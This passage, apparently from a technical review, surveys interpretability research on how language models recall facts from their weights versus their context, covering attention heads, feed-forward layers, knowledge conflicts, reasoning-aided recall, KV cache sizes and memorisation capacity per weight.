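*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found several mechanisms working in parallel, unlike the single chain of operations in the three-step account. The evidence comes mainly from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Some attention heads read from the subject and favour its attributes regardless of the question. Others read from the relation and favour many possible answers of the right type. A third group does both, and the feed-forward layers also favour answers of the right type.

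Suppose the subject heads add 2 points each to the scores of "Budapest" and "Danube", while the relation heads add 2 points each to "Budapest" and "Vienna". "Budapest" then scores 4 and the others score 2. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so "Budapest" is about seven times as likely as either of the other words, even though each group of heads raised another word just as much.

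This also suggests why wrong answers can be plausible. If the weights store little about the subject, the relation heads still raise the scores of capitals, and one of those capitals may score highest. The subject heads can also interfere. With the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still raise the score of "basketball".

The balance between attention and feed-forward layers also varies across model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on several of them. The results for GPT and Llama models matched the earlier findings, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more at the subject than feed-forward layers did. Corrupting those attention layers made little difference, but blocking their output completely gave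 a result that agreed with the tracing. The main comparison used small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 100 facts for each.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives mathematical constructions in which either a feed-forward layer or attention alone selects the requested attribute, so the architecture does not force one division of labour between them. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) found that the relation a text expresses can be identified from the outputs of individual attention heads. A simple classifier trained on these outputs picked the right one of five relations about 90% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 65% when it could use only the information the heads had taken from the first-mentioned entity, so much of the information about the relation comes from elsewhere in the text. Researchers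 still use the idea of recall in feed-forward layers, for instance in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), but it describes only part of the process.

### Stored facts and accessible facts

If recall takes several steps, a fact can be in the weights and still not reach the output. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on it without search or other tools.

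One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model stores this fact, the researchers give it the original Wikipedia text up to the word before "Boardwalk" and ask it to continue. A second version of this test ends with a question instead. To test whether the fact is accessible, they leave out the text and ask where Oasis played its first gig. They also ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each of these two questions has two wordings.

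Every model answers each question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, leaving out those that can't be graded as right or wrong, then a fact is

- encoded, or stored, if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one of the two completion tasks;
- known, or accessible, if $g(q) > 0.5$ for all four ordinary questions.

Suppose a model continues the Wikipedia text correctly seven times out of eight but names Oasis only three times out of eight. It stores the fact but does not count as knowing it in this sense.

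GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models at the time, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to access between a quarter and a third. Among smaller models, increasing size mainly improved storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while the share stored but inaccessible grew.

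Failures to access stored facts were concentrated among rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it could access 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. GPT-5 succeeded on 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. With multiple-choice answers, however, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the link between the Boardwalk and Oasis even when they couldn't produce the name. A similar asymmetry appears after fine-tuning.

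Some of the gap between storage and access comes from the definitions, because a fact needs only one success to count as stored but four to count as known. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would appear to store $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts and know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. The difference in standards also affects the comparison between popular and rare facts. The comparison between direct and reversed questions is safer because the same standard applies to both.

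### Rare topics and small models

Access also depends on how often a topic occurs in the training data. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated system checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and another model judged their relevance. Together these two checks gave a quality score from 0 to 1.

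For 16 models with published sizes, the scores followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for its frequency in the training data. $P$ is the number of weights, which has to be in billions for the fitted values to make sense. The formula gives these scores for two model sizes:

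| Topic | 8 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) | 0.04 | 0.35 |

By this formula, a model must be about twice as large to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works. Model size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and model size alone explained 42%.

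Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference. A model has to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the representations overlap, which creates noise. Frequent training examples strengthen the signal for a concept, and a larger model has less noise because it has more room. Recall succeeds when the signal exceeds the noise. Among the papers that models cited correctly, the median citation count was 2,419 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-weight version, which fits this explanation.

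The study is correlational, however, and covers only scholarly references in English. It also can't distinguish a reference that the model doesn't store from one that it stores but fails to produce. A model might recall weakly stored information when it is given the original Wikipedia paragraph but not when it is given only the name of a topic, which would reconcile these results with those of Calderon and colleagues.

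### Recovering facts by reasoning

Many current models can write out intermediate text before they answer. This helped the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' study recall facts, even though a question such as where Oasis first played, unlike a mathematics problem, has no steps to work through. These models then failed to access only 11% to 12% of the facts. In models trained to reason this way, writing intermediate text recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly accessible, compared with at most 20% of those that didn't seem to be stored. This difference is better evidence for hidden facts than the gap between the two definitions.

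Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps. They used three models that let users switch reasoning on or off, and measured how often a correct answer appeared within up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this rate for every model, and in one case nearly doubled it.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. On the first set, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

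The content of the reasoning helps too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name if it answered immediately. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and added the listed facts to the prompt, except the statement that named the tenth king. The model still answered correctly. When the prompt contained meaningless text of similar length instead, the model named the seventh king.

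Reasoning therefore combines the two kinds of recall. The model first retrieves related facts from its weights and writes them into the context, where attention can use them as cues for recalling the missing fact. False facts enter the context in the same way. On the second set of questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

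*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't automatically reason in the way that best helps recall, but that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers, can help. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that it can also improve recall without any reasoning text. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to answer questions directly and tested them on different facts. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. For example, Llama 3.1's accuracy on questions that people had typed into Google rose from 30% to 46%.

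The training seems to make existing facts easier to reach. Before it, the models could usually find the same answers within 256 attempts, and afterwards they often needed only one or two. Training on other facts even led a model to answer 6% to 13% of the questions it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Rewarding correct answers can't work if the model almost never produces one, and the training brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a difficult benchmark on which the models had started at around 4% to 5%.

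### What the errors look like

When recall from the weights fails, a model often invents something plausible. The smallest Llama model in Smith and colleagues' study produced 215 references, and the study's system could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. A Qwen model gave a first author the surname "Smith" in all 24 topics. Larger models more often cited a real paper and got a detail wrong.

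The evidence only partly supports the idea that failures of retention in context look different from failures of recall from the weights, with items left out, swapped or replaced by a neighbour on the list. In needle tests by Wu and colleagues, disabling some of a model's retrieval heads made it omit part of the answer, while disabling all of them made it invent one. These models were damaged, and the tests don't show that intact models swap items or replace them with neighbours. Recall from the weights can also produce a neighbour, as when Gemini named the seventh king of Nepal instead of the tenth.

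The type of error does not reliably show which kind of recall failed. If a model answers "movie" instead of "notion" and both words were on the list, it probably used the context. A word that was not on the list is harder to interpret, because a model that can't find an item in its context may answer from its weights instead.

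## Do the two kinds of recall use different parts of the network, and which prevails when they disagree?

Neurologists use double dissociations to judge whether two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) gives the example of patients who lose the ability to read after a brain injury but can still write, and others who lose the ability to write but can still read. Either group alone would prove little, because the lost skill might simply be easier to damage. Finding both groups rules out that explanation.

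There is strong evidence that damage to a transformer can destroy recall from context but spare recall from the weights. The evidence for the reverse is weaker, and some parts of the network seem to serve both kinds of recall.

### Disabling heads that read from the context

Wu and colleagues' retrieval score rewards a head for attending to the same token that the model outputs, so it misses heads that help with answers the text only implies. Suppose a text says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in Paris. A useful head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make "Yuki" more likely. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore scored heads by how much they push the model towards the right answer. When a head reads from position $j$, its contribution is

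$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, u^\top W_O \, v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value there. The matrix $W_O$ converts the head's output into a change to the model's vector, and $u$ is the vector the model's last step uses for the correct answer token. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but contributes almost nothing towards "Yuki", while another gives it 8% and contributes 1.3. A head's final score is its contribution from the needle minus its average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text.

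Gema and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on NoLiMa, a set of needle tests in which the model has to work out the answer from the needle's meaning. The texts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the score, from 0 to 1, measured how far the output overlapped with the correct answer. To disable a head, they replaced its query with a fixed average, so the head could no longer search for anything specific. The intact model scored 0.401. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest contributions lowered the score to 0.000, while disabling the 50 that ranked highest on a measure like Wu and colleagues' lowered it only to 0.292. Disabling random heads hardly changed it.

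They then tested the damaged model on questions with no text to search. Some asked which country a city belongs to, others asked about popular subjects, such as who the mother of Jesus was, and the rest were sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its original level. The dissociation score combines the two results. If $R_0$ and $P_0$ are the intact model's scores for retrieval and for these other questions, and $R(k)$ and $P(k)$ are the scores with $k$ heads disabled, then

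$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

A score of 1 means that the damage eliminated retrieval without lowering accuracy on the other questions. If retrieval fell from 0.401 to 0 while accuracy on the other questions fell from 0.80 to 0.76, the score would be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. In all six models tested, damaging heads chosen by their contribution produced a higher maximum score than damaging heads chosen in other ways.

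Retrieval stayed near its original level when Gema and colleagues disabled heads that pushed strongly towards the right answer from parts of the text outside the needle. They ran this check because the method picks heads that push towards the right answer, so the test could be circular if disabling any such heads lowered the score.

The model could evidently still use information from a short prompt, since it had to take 47 and 23 from the arithmetic question. But the retrieval texts ran to thousands of tokens and the other questions to a single line, so some of the 50 heads may matter for long texts in general. The factual questions were also easy, and a damaged model might still name the mother of Jesus even if it had lost rarer facts.

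Other methods also suggest that the two kinds of recall use different parts of the network. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, ran a model alongside a copy with its retrieval heads disabled and lowered the probability of tokens that the copy rated as likely. With an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, this raised accuracy on passages with altered answers from 60.6% to 64.4%. Accuracy on trivia questions without a passage barely changed, from 56.6% to 56.9%. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes an experiment that shuffled part of a model's vectors between positions in the text, without targeting heads. This "dark" part has little direct effect on the choice of the next token. Shuffling it weakened the model's use of context but had comparatively little effect on its answers to yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities.

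### Training a model without names

The reverse case requires a network that can't recall facts but can still use a text. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) produced one in *Knowledgeless Language Models* by changing the training data. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities with markers such as PERSON184, keeping the same marker for each name throughout a document. They then trained pairs of models with the same design and settings, one model in each pair on the original text and the other on the anonymised version.

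The anonymised models answered factual questions at close to chance without a passage, but did slightly better than their counterparts when given one. The table shows accuracy in per cent with a passage on two sets of questions, SQuAD and Natural Questions.

| Model | Training tokens | SQuAD, original text | SQuAD, anonymised | Natural Questions, original text | Natural Questions, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
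| SmolLM, 135 million weights | 2.5 billion | 15.2 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 2.5 billion | 50.5 | 53.9 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion weights | 20 billion | 49.8 | 56.7 | 25.9 | 30.6 |

Some of the advantage may come from the markers. Cohen and colleagues also anonymised the test questions and passages, then put the names back into the answers, so an anonymised model could choose from a few conspicuous markers, each labelled as a person, a place or something else. The models weren't entirely free of facts either, because the name-finding software missed 10% to 13% of the names, and numbers and dates stayed in.

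Cohen and colleagues compared two ways of training, whereas an ablation removes something from a trained model. The anonymised models never had the facts, and their networks may have developed differently from the start. The results show that a transformer can learn to use its context without learning much about named people and places. They can't show which weights hold such facts in an ordinary model, or whether one could remove those weights without harming anything else.

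### Removing facts from a trained model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, damaged a model that had already learned its facts. Their method splits the weight matrices of feed-forward layers into components and ranks them by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when a component changes. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for components that matter for many of the texts and low for those that matter for only a few. The researchers expected to find memorised material in the low-curvature components.

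The table shows how much of its original accuracy OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, kept after the low-curvature components were removed from three of its later layers.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting passages memorised from the training data | 3–16% |

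Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78%. The edited model also sometimes set out a sum correctly but got the answer wrong. In one problem about sheep, it wrote the same working as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Together with the head ablations, this is a partial double dissociation. Disabling attention heads destroyed retrieval from the context and spared recall of facts, while editing feed-forward weights harmed recall of facts more than the use of a source text. The second effect is much smaller, because the edited model kept at least 74% of its accuracy on questions asked without a source. It is also less specific, since arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. The edit therefore seems to have removed narrowly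 used weights of many kinds, including some that hold facts. The two experiments also used different models and questions. A stronger test would apply both kinds of damage to the same model and ask for the same facts with and without a text.

### Parts that both kinds of recall need

Saldaña Ulloa's results suggest that copying from the context depends on feed-forward layers as well as attention heads, so the two kinds of recall are not strictly divided between them. In eight small models, he disabled either the strongest induction head or the entire feed-forward step in the same layer, and measured how well the model could copy a sequence. Disabling the feed-forward step did more harm in five of the eight. In the 70-million-weight Pythia, for example, the copying score changed by 2.16 without the feed-forward step and by 1.41 without the head. In the 160-million-weight version, disabling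 the head had the larger effect, changing the score by 1.65, compared with 0.65 for the feed-forward step.

This comparison is uneven because a feed-forward step contains far more weights than one head. Saldaña Ulloa also set the outputs to zero, and Fittschen and colleagues' results suggest that doing so can stop a model from copying even if the layer doesn't store the list.

Attention heads take part in both kinds of recall, so researchers have also looked for heads that specialise in one or the other. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that contradict a well-known fact. One prompt contains the statement "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. A model can answer "London" from the context or "Warsaw" from its weights.

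For each of the 384 heads in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, they measured whether its output favoured the city in the prompt or the memorised one. They called heads that consistently favoured the memorised city "memory heads" and heads that consistently favoured the city in the prompt "in-context heads". Then they multiplied one memory head's values by −0.7, which reversed its effect. Across about 63,000 prompts, answers taken from the context rose from 26% to 86%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

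This effect didn't extend to other subjects. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to facts from other fields, such as which company makes a product, both kinds of answer became rarer and the model produced more invalid answers. The head mostly promotes geographical words, so it seems to supply geographical knowledge rather than memorised facts in general.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) took the idea further by removing whole groups of "memory heads" or "context heads" to steer a model towards one source or the other, but acknowledges that these heads may have other functions. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that a head's role can reverse depending on the prompt. They compared prompts containing one false sentence with prompts containing a whole passage that supports the false claim. In Gemma-2b, they took the four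 heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer after a single false sentence, and removed the same heads when the prompt contained a whole passage. The table shows the change in that probability, in percentage points.

| Head removed | One false sentence | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
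| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

With the supporting passage, removing either of the last two heads made the model less likely to follow the context. The effects of disabling several heads weren't additive either. Disabling the most helpful head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads process vectors that earlier heads have altered, so disabling an earlier head can change what a later one does.

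Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head could do both jobs. In their two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can attend to a word that the first layer has marked for copying, or to the subject of a stored fact. If both are present, the model gives the memorised answer when

$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the memorised answer. With $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$ and both other numbers equal to 1, copying wins by about 20 to 7. If $C_4$ rises to 3, the memorised answer wins by about 22 to 20. Disabling the first-layer head removes the cue for copying, and the second-layer head then recalls facts. In a simplified version of this model, ordinary training on both tasks produces such a head.

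Conflict prompts also make heads look more opposed than they may be. Raising the probability of "Warsaw" lowers that of "London", so a head that only supports "Warsaw" will appear to suppress "London". *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* also scores an unrelated third answer to account for this. When the experiment disrupted the use of context, the memorised answer didn't score higher than the unrelated one. The models seemed to default to generally plausible words, so weakening one source doesn't automatically strengthen the other.

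### Which answer prevails

Yu and colleagues found that models gave the memorised capital more often when they had more weights and when the country appeared often in the training data. Models were less likely to answer with the city in the false statement if it was a common one, such as Beijing, than if it was a rarely mentioned one, such as Palikir.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book and which sport an athlete plays. Larger models again gave memorised answers more often. The rank correlation between size and the share of such answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. The correlation varied by model family, and for capitals it was a weak 0.14 among the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions.

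Part of this trend comes from some models having no answer to compete with the context, rather than from a preference for the context. When Fouilhé and colleagues left out the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name the author of a single book in the test. Capitals give a fairer comparison, since models with at least 1.4 billion weights could name at least 85% of them. For capitals, the correlation with size across all 31 models was 0.48.

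The effect of frequency held in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. These may have been trained on so much text that they store even rarely mentioned countries firmly. Or the estimate of how common each name is may not match Qwen3's training data, which is not public.

Wording mattered far more than one would expect if models had a stable preference for one source. In Qwen3-14B, the false statement stayed the same and only the request after it changed:

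| Request after the false statement | Memorised answers |
|---|---|
| A direct question, as in the original experiment | 0% |
| "The capital of Poland is" | 71% |
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | 95% |

The 32-billion-weight version moved from 2% to 95%. GPT-2 models were much steadier, with differences of 7 to 16 percentage points between the wordings.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. The share fell by an average of 13 points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it rose by 21 points in the versions trained to follow instructions and fell by 5 in those trained to reason. For book authors, it fell by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 62 in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 of the same size. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text and allowed only ten tokens for an answer,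 so these figures may not apply to a chat product or a model that has room to reason.

The rest of the context also matters. A passage that supported the false claim made all 31 models more likely to follow it, typically by 19 points. When the claim was stated twice, every Pythia model gave context-based answers between 85% and 97% of the time. Placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of context-based answers from 29% to 93% in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B.

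The outcome also depends on how certain a model is of its own answer. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which models tended to follow the context when they were uncertain. It also points out that a single answer reveals little about certainty. A model might give three possible answers 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, so that two are equally likely, or 60%, 20% and 20%, so that one is clearly the most likely. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is about 1.37 bits in both. Xiao and colleagues therefore collect 100 answers to 20 wordings of each question and test statistically which answers stand out. Most conflict experiments take one answer per prompt, so they can't distinguish a model that is certain of "Warsaw" from one that is almost as likely to name another city.

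### Ignoring the context is different from forgetting it

Suppose a model reads that the capital of Poland is London, then answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. A test that accepts only "London" would count this as a failure to remember the text, even though the keys and values for "London" are still in the cache and the model may be able to use them.

Yu and colleagues' experiment shows that information from the prompt is often still available when the model answers from memory. They took 100 prompts to which the Pythia model had given the memorised capital and reversed the effect of its memory head. In 86 of them, the answer changed to the city in the prompt. Nothing else would have led the model to that particular city, so the information must have been available all along. Results from Qwen3-14B give similar evidence without any intervention. The model ignored the false statement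 95% of the time after "Of course" but always preferred the false capital when asked a direct question.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, switched models between copying from the context and recalling from the weights by adding vectors to the models' internal activity. They could make a model copy any token from its context, but restoring recall was harder. Copying could be triggered from several places in the input, while recall depended on changes at the tokens of the competing answer and failed more easily. Yu and colleagues had run into the same difficulty when strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%.

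The memorised answer also survives when a model follows the context, because reading a prompt doesn't change the weights. Li and colleagues recovered such answers by running each prompt twice. They recorded the outputs of a few attention heads that had reliable effects in every type of conflict, then added scaled copies of those outputs to the same heads in the second run. After passages that supported a false claim, Gemma-2b gave the true answer only 0.2% of the time. The intervention raised this to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it reached with no false claim in the prompt. For Llama 2, the figures were 0.2%, 83.0% and 82.5%.

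A passage can keep a model from recalling a stored fact even when the passage doesn't contradict that fact. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports tests with questions that models had answered correctly on their own. When a 7-billion-weight model also received passages from a search, its accuracy on these questions fell by 51 percentage points. It fell by 42 points even when the passages were chosen to contain the answer. The scoring required an exact match, so some of these losses may be correct answers in different words. Still, a wrong answer from a model that was given a text is poor evidence that the weights lack the fact. To check, one has to ask again without the text. Similarly, if a model answered "Warsaw", one has to ask what the text said to learn whether the model can still report "London".

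## How much can each store, and at what cost?

Suppose a program draws 10,000 words at random from a vocabulary of 8,192, with repeats allowed. Each word is one of 2¹³ equally likely choices, so it carries 13 bits of information, and the list carries 130,000 bits, or about 16 kilobytes. Because the words are random, grammar and meaning don't help a model predict them, so it needs all 130,000 bits from its context or its weights to recite the list without error.

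### The list in the cache

In GPT-2, every attention head has its own keys and values. Many newer models save memory by having several heads share a set, which engineers call a key-value head. The cache for one token then takes

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \text{ bytes}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ the number of entries in each key and $b$ the number of bytes per entry. The factor of 2 covers keys and values.

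*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 models. The version with 8 billion weights has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 entries per token. At 2 bytes (16 bits) per entry, a token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes (128 KiB). A list of 10,000 words takes 1.3 gigabytes if each word is one token with no separators, and twice that with commas between the words. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a total of 16.8 gigabytes for the keys and values of 128,000 tokens in the same model, slightly more than its weights take at the same precision.

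The cache is about 80,000 times the size of the information in the list. The extra memory only saves the model from reprocessing the words for every new token, and adds no information about the list.

The ratio is also large for ordinary text. Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, propose storing the caches of a personal assistant's past conversations. They estimate that a year of conversations at 30,000 tokens a day would take up about 49 megabytes as text but 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes as cache, depending on the model.

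### Smaller caches

Sharing keys and values between attention heads makes the cache much smaller. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates the cache size for Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers like the small Llama 3 but a separate key-value head for each of its 32 attention heads. Each token takes four times as much memory as in the small Llama 3.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further by storing one compressed vector per token in each layer, shared by all the heads. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. It still holds a separate record for every token in the list.

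Other designs replace some attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size state. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which a $d \times d$ matrix takes the place of the growing list of keys and values. In the simplest version, the layer adds each key-value pair to a matrix $S$ and reads a value by multiplying $S$ by its key:

$$S = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad S k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

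The last sum is interference from the other pairs. It disappears if all the keys are perpendicular to one another, but a space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ such keys. With $d = 128$, one matrix can hold 128 pairs without interference, but a list of 10,000 words has 9,999 pairs of neighbours. A real model has many of these matrices and can learn to erase old pairs, so 128 words isn't its limit. Still, a fixed-size state loses detail as the text grows, much as the LSTM that Armeni and colleagues tested kept only the gist of its list.

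Developers therefore tend to combine the two types of layer. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, has three fixed-state layers for every layer of full attention, so only 16 of its 64 layers add to the cache as the text grows (*Minima-KV*, 2026). The attention layers seem to matter most for using the context. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested two small hybrid models on tasks a model can learn from examples in its context. Amplifying the relevant heads in the attention layers improved performance, while amplifying those in the fixed-state layers helped little or did harm. The tasks didn't include recalling lists.

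A sliding-window layer keeps keys and values only for the most recent tokens, so its cache stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Information about older words can then reach the layer only through the vectors of later tokens, which are poorly suited to exact copying. With 40 such layers and a window of 100 tokens, this information could come from up to about 4,000 tokens back.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines sliding windows with a compressed cache for the whole context. Several layers share this cache, which stores most of its numbers at 4 bits each. The cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model. The table compares the models, leaving out fixed states and sliding windows, whose size doesn't depend on the length of a long text.

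| Model | Main way of saving memory | Bytes per token | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 524,288 | 5.2 GB |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Shared keys and values | 131,072 | 1.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One compressed vector per layer | about 70,000 | 0.7 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed state in three of four layers | 65,536 | 0.66 GB |
| Kimi Linear | Fixed states and compressed vectors | about 8,100 | 81 MB |
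| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed cache shared between layers | 890 | 8.9 MB |

Even 8.9 megabytes is about 550 times the information in the list, so there is enough room to store every word. However, the model's layers read only the entries that score highest for the current query, so a word could be in the cache and still go unread. Cache size limits how much a model can store, but finding out how many items it can use requires tests on long lists.

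### How many bits fit in a weight?

Researchers measure the capacity of weights by training models on data whose information content they know exactly. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Suppose a token has 8,192 possible values and the trained model gives the right one a probability of one half. Specifying the token then takes 1 bit instead of 13, so the other 12 bits came from the weights. Summing the bits that came from the weights over the whole dataset gives the amount memorised. In hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

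At that rate, the list of 10,000 words would fill about 36,000 weights. At 16 bits each, those weights take up 72 kilobytes, about 18,000 times less than the list's cache in Llama 3. The 36,000 weights are the list's share of a large model. A network with only that many weights couldn't recite the list, because giving each of the 8,192 possible words a vector of just five numbers would already take 40,960 weights.

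Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts instead. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models from scratch on short biographies. They counted only the information in the names and attributes:

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0/e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0/e^{p_2})}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of weights, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ the number of possible sets of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average surprisal for a name and for a person's attributes, using natural logarithms. Even a model that has learned 10 million people perfectly can't predict whose biography comes next, so $e^{p_1}$ is 10 million and each name counts for $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Each person's attributes add 47.6 bits, for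 a total of 516 million bits across all 10 million people. Models with 1 million to 500 million weights peaked at 2 to 2.3 bits per weight, so storing these people would take around 250 million weights.

The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The estimate from random data counts every token, while the formula for biographies leaves out the English phrases that the model also uses weights to learn. That formula also gives a lower bound, so the weights may contain more than it counts. Any extra room needed to make facts usable in answers probably explains little of the gap. Capacity was only slightly below 2 bits per weight when each person had a single, fixed biography, even though earlier work by the same researchers had found facts learned from such text almost impossible to extract. The 3.6-bit estimate is a better fit for a random list learned word for word.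 At 2 bits, the list would fill 65,000 weights.

Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 didn't reduce capacity, but storing them at 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Removing all the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 after shorter training but made almost no difference after long training, which is further evidence that attention weights can store facts.

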